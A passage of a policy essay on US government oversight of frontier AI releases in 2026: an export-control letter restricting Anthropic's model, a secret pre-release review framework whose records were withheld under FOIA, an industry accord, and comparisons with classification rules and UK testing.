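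That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of "approve" a week earlier, although he was talking about a model under export control. OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, but a competitor had just lost two products worldwide, which gave OpenAI a strong reason not to. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because the company had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June.

The GPT-5.6 case also weakens the theory that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation. OpenAI also faced a limit within two weeks. But that limit came as a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its models were in use, which did far more damage.

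### Whether hosted access is an export

The letter depended on whether, under the law, Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks Fable a question and gets an answer. No court seems to have decided this.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" notice to the company. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

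To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce needed the deemed-export rule, which applies to the release of technology or source code. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Under the department's 2016 rule, merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. For users abroad, the letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the country, but the weights stay on the provider's computers.

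The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers let the competitor copy much of the model, access could amount to a slow release of the technology. The essay counters that engineers can also recover something like the source code from a compiled program, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover compiled programs.

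Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory fits a working exploit much better than a holiday plan, so it only weakly supports a ban on all foreign use. He finds the case for control strongest for the model's weights. A rule on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its customers, and it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

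In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote is also evidence that Commerce doesn't clearly have this power under current law.

Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never rule on the main question, and the department could try the same approach again.

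### A seven-page secret

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials now choose which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

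The government answered on 30 October and withheld all 30 records in full, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and index, which describe the records.

| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
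| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The 28 messages in this index name trusted partners whom the government has cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists they had received, so developers seem to propose their own customers and the government clears them. The first message is from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Mythos, more than a month before the framework was finished.

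The government cites the draft order as its record of the framework's legal authority, so the public can't read the government's account of why the framework is lawful.

### Astra and the question of how voluntary this is

OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to the review before releasing it on 3 September. It was the first model the company had rated as having a critical level of cyber capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the process wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it", and called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Neither side seems to have published how long the review took or what it changed.

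When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer that stays out may also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

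The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is left-leaning and harshly critical of this president, but Kessler's answer supports much of its case. Still, no developer is publicly known to have released a covered model after refusing the review, so it is uncertain how the government would respond.

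The newest development is a separate agreement that the administration calls its AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates are public, unlike the framework, but they concern how companies supervise their models rather than who gets a model first.

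### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

There are sensible reasons for secrecy. A published benchmark would show foreign hackers which kinds of attack the government can recognise, as Hickok acknowledges. A developer could also use it to train a model to score just below the threshold without making the model much safer. And thieves could use a list of trusted partners to decide whose logins to steal.

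The government can publish part of the framework and keep the rest secret, much as an examiner publishes a syllabus but not the questions. For example, the NSA could announce that a model counts as covered if it can break into a fully patched business network without human help, and keep the test networks classified. It could also publish how many partners it has cleared and in which industries, without naming them.

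A public threshold also has weaknesses. According to Tech Policy Press, a limit based on computing power is easy to measure, but developers can design around it, and later training can make a model more capable without crossing it. Any threshold, public or classified, should therefore be only a first filter in its view, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on how the developer plans to release the model.

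Smaller developers probably lose the most from the framework's secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies can't plan for rules they haven't read. If the text is classified, they would also need staff with clearances to read it, which is much easier for a company of OpenAI's size.

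Deadlines matter because models are replaced quickly. Between June and November, a new version of Fable arrived about every 11 weeks. A 30-day review would take up almost two-fifths of that time unless it overlapped with the company's own testing. A time limit on the partner stage would help developers plan and would help defenders who aren't on the partner list.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that government involvement in choosing partners could let it act against companies it is in conflict with. The Center for American Progress imagines officials clearing one political party's national committee before an election but not the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened,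 but if it had, the only record might be among the 46 withheld pages.

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would similarly give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A temporary power with a fast appeal seems the best answer to the usual objection that a dangerous model could do its damage before a legal dispute is settled.

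Some of the technical standards could come from industry. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale covers how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June finding would have scored low on at least the first of these. Officials should be careful about adopting a scale that the companies wrote for themselves, but it would at least give both sides the same criteria to argue about.

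### How this compares with classification

The classification system is slow and keeps too much secret, but it protects people from arbitrary decisions better than either of the new arrangements does.

| | Classifying information | Executive Order 14409 | The June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public order with three levels of damage and eight subjects | Classified threshold | Public regulations, but no detailed reason given to Anthropic |
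| Who decides | An identifiable official with written authority | NSA director for covered models; developers and unnamed officials for partners | Commerce Department |
| Time limit | A date or event for declassification | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage | Lasted 18 days |
| Challenge | Holders can object and appeal to an interagency panel | No enforceable rights | Apply for a licence or sue |

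The last row shows the largest difference. By its terms, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can only ask the agency to reconsider. A bank that isn't chosen as a trusted partner may never learn that it was considered. The June letter left Anthropic with somewhat more recourse, but the law behind export controls exempts decisions under it from much of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face.

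The government's letter in the Protect Democracy case also shows why written criteria are useful. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The standard for Secret is "serious damage" and the standard for Top Secret is "exceptionally grave damage," so the letter's phrase matches neither. This may only be loose drafting. But because the classification criteria are public, outsiders can notice the mismatch and ask which level the government means, whereas they cannot check a decision about a covered model this way.

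The comparison is unfair to the new system in one respect, because choosing trusted partners is closer to releasing software than to classifying it, and people have never had strong rights to appeal when an agency refuses them a copy. Even so, a full Pentagon distribution statement usually gives the reason for a restriction, the date and the office to contact. Officials could include the same three things in every message about trusted partners with almost no extra work.

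### Allies and the UK's testers

American officials can already share restricted material with friendly countries by naming them in a "REL TO" marking. The June letter didn't distinguish between friendly countries and others, so it treated a British bank's security team the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The relief of 26 June applied only to US organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for the international members of Project Glasswing.

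Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention allies. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) left open whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, because the framework's text was still secret.

Officials have some reason to be careful about widening access, since every extra organisation is another place where someone could steal a login. But allied countries use much of the same software. If a British hospital has to wait months for a tool that American hospitals already have, criminals may find the flaws in its systems first. The hospital will benefit when flaws found by American partners lead to patches for widely used products such as Windows, but those patches won't fix software that only the hospital uses.

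Britain has one form of early access through its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release by agreement with the developers. Levi and colleagues describe this as a more institutionalised government role than the American framework provides. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists the institute's evaluations of whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how well people can monitor it.

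This access depends on American companies and, since June, on the American government. The institute's foreign staff presumably lost the use of Fable on 12 June along with everyone else, and if the licence requirement had lasted longer, they could not have checked the repair. The United States and Britain already exchange a great deal of secret intelligence, so the NSA could share its benchmark with British officials, but neither government seems to have said whether the NSA has done so.

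The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models but no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Altman expects cooperation with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries to become more important as models improve. For that to work, the foreign institutes would need a dependable right to test models early. A simple first step would be a written exemption from any future letter like the one in June.
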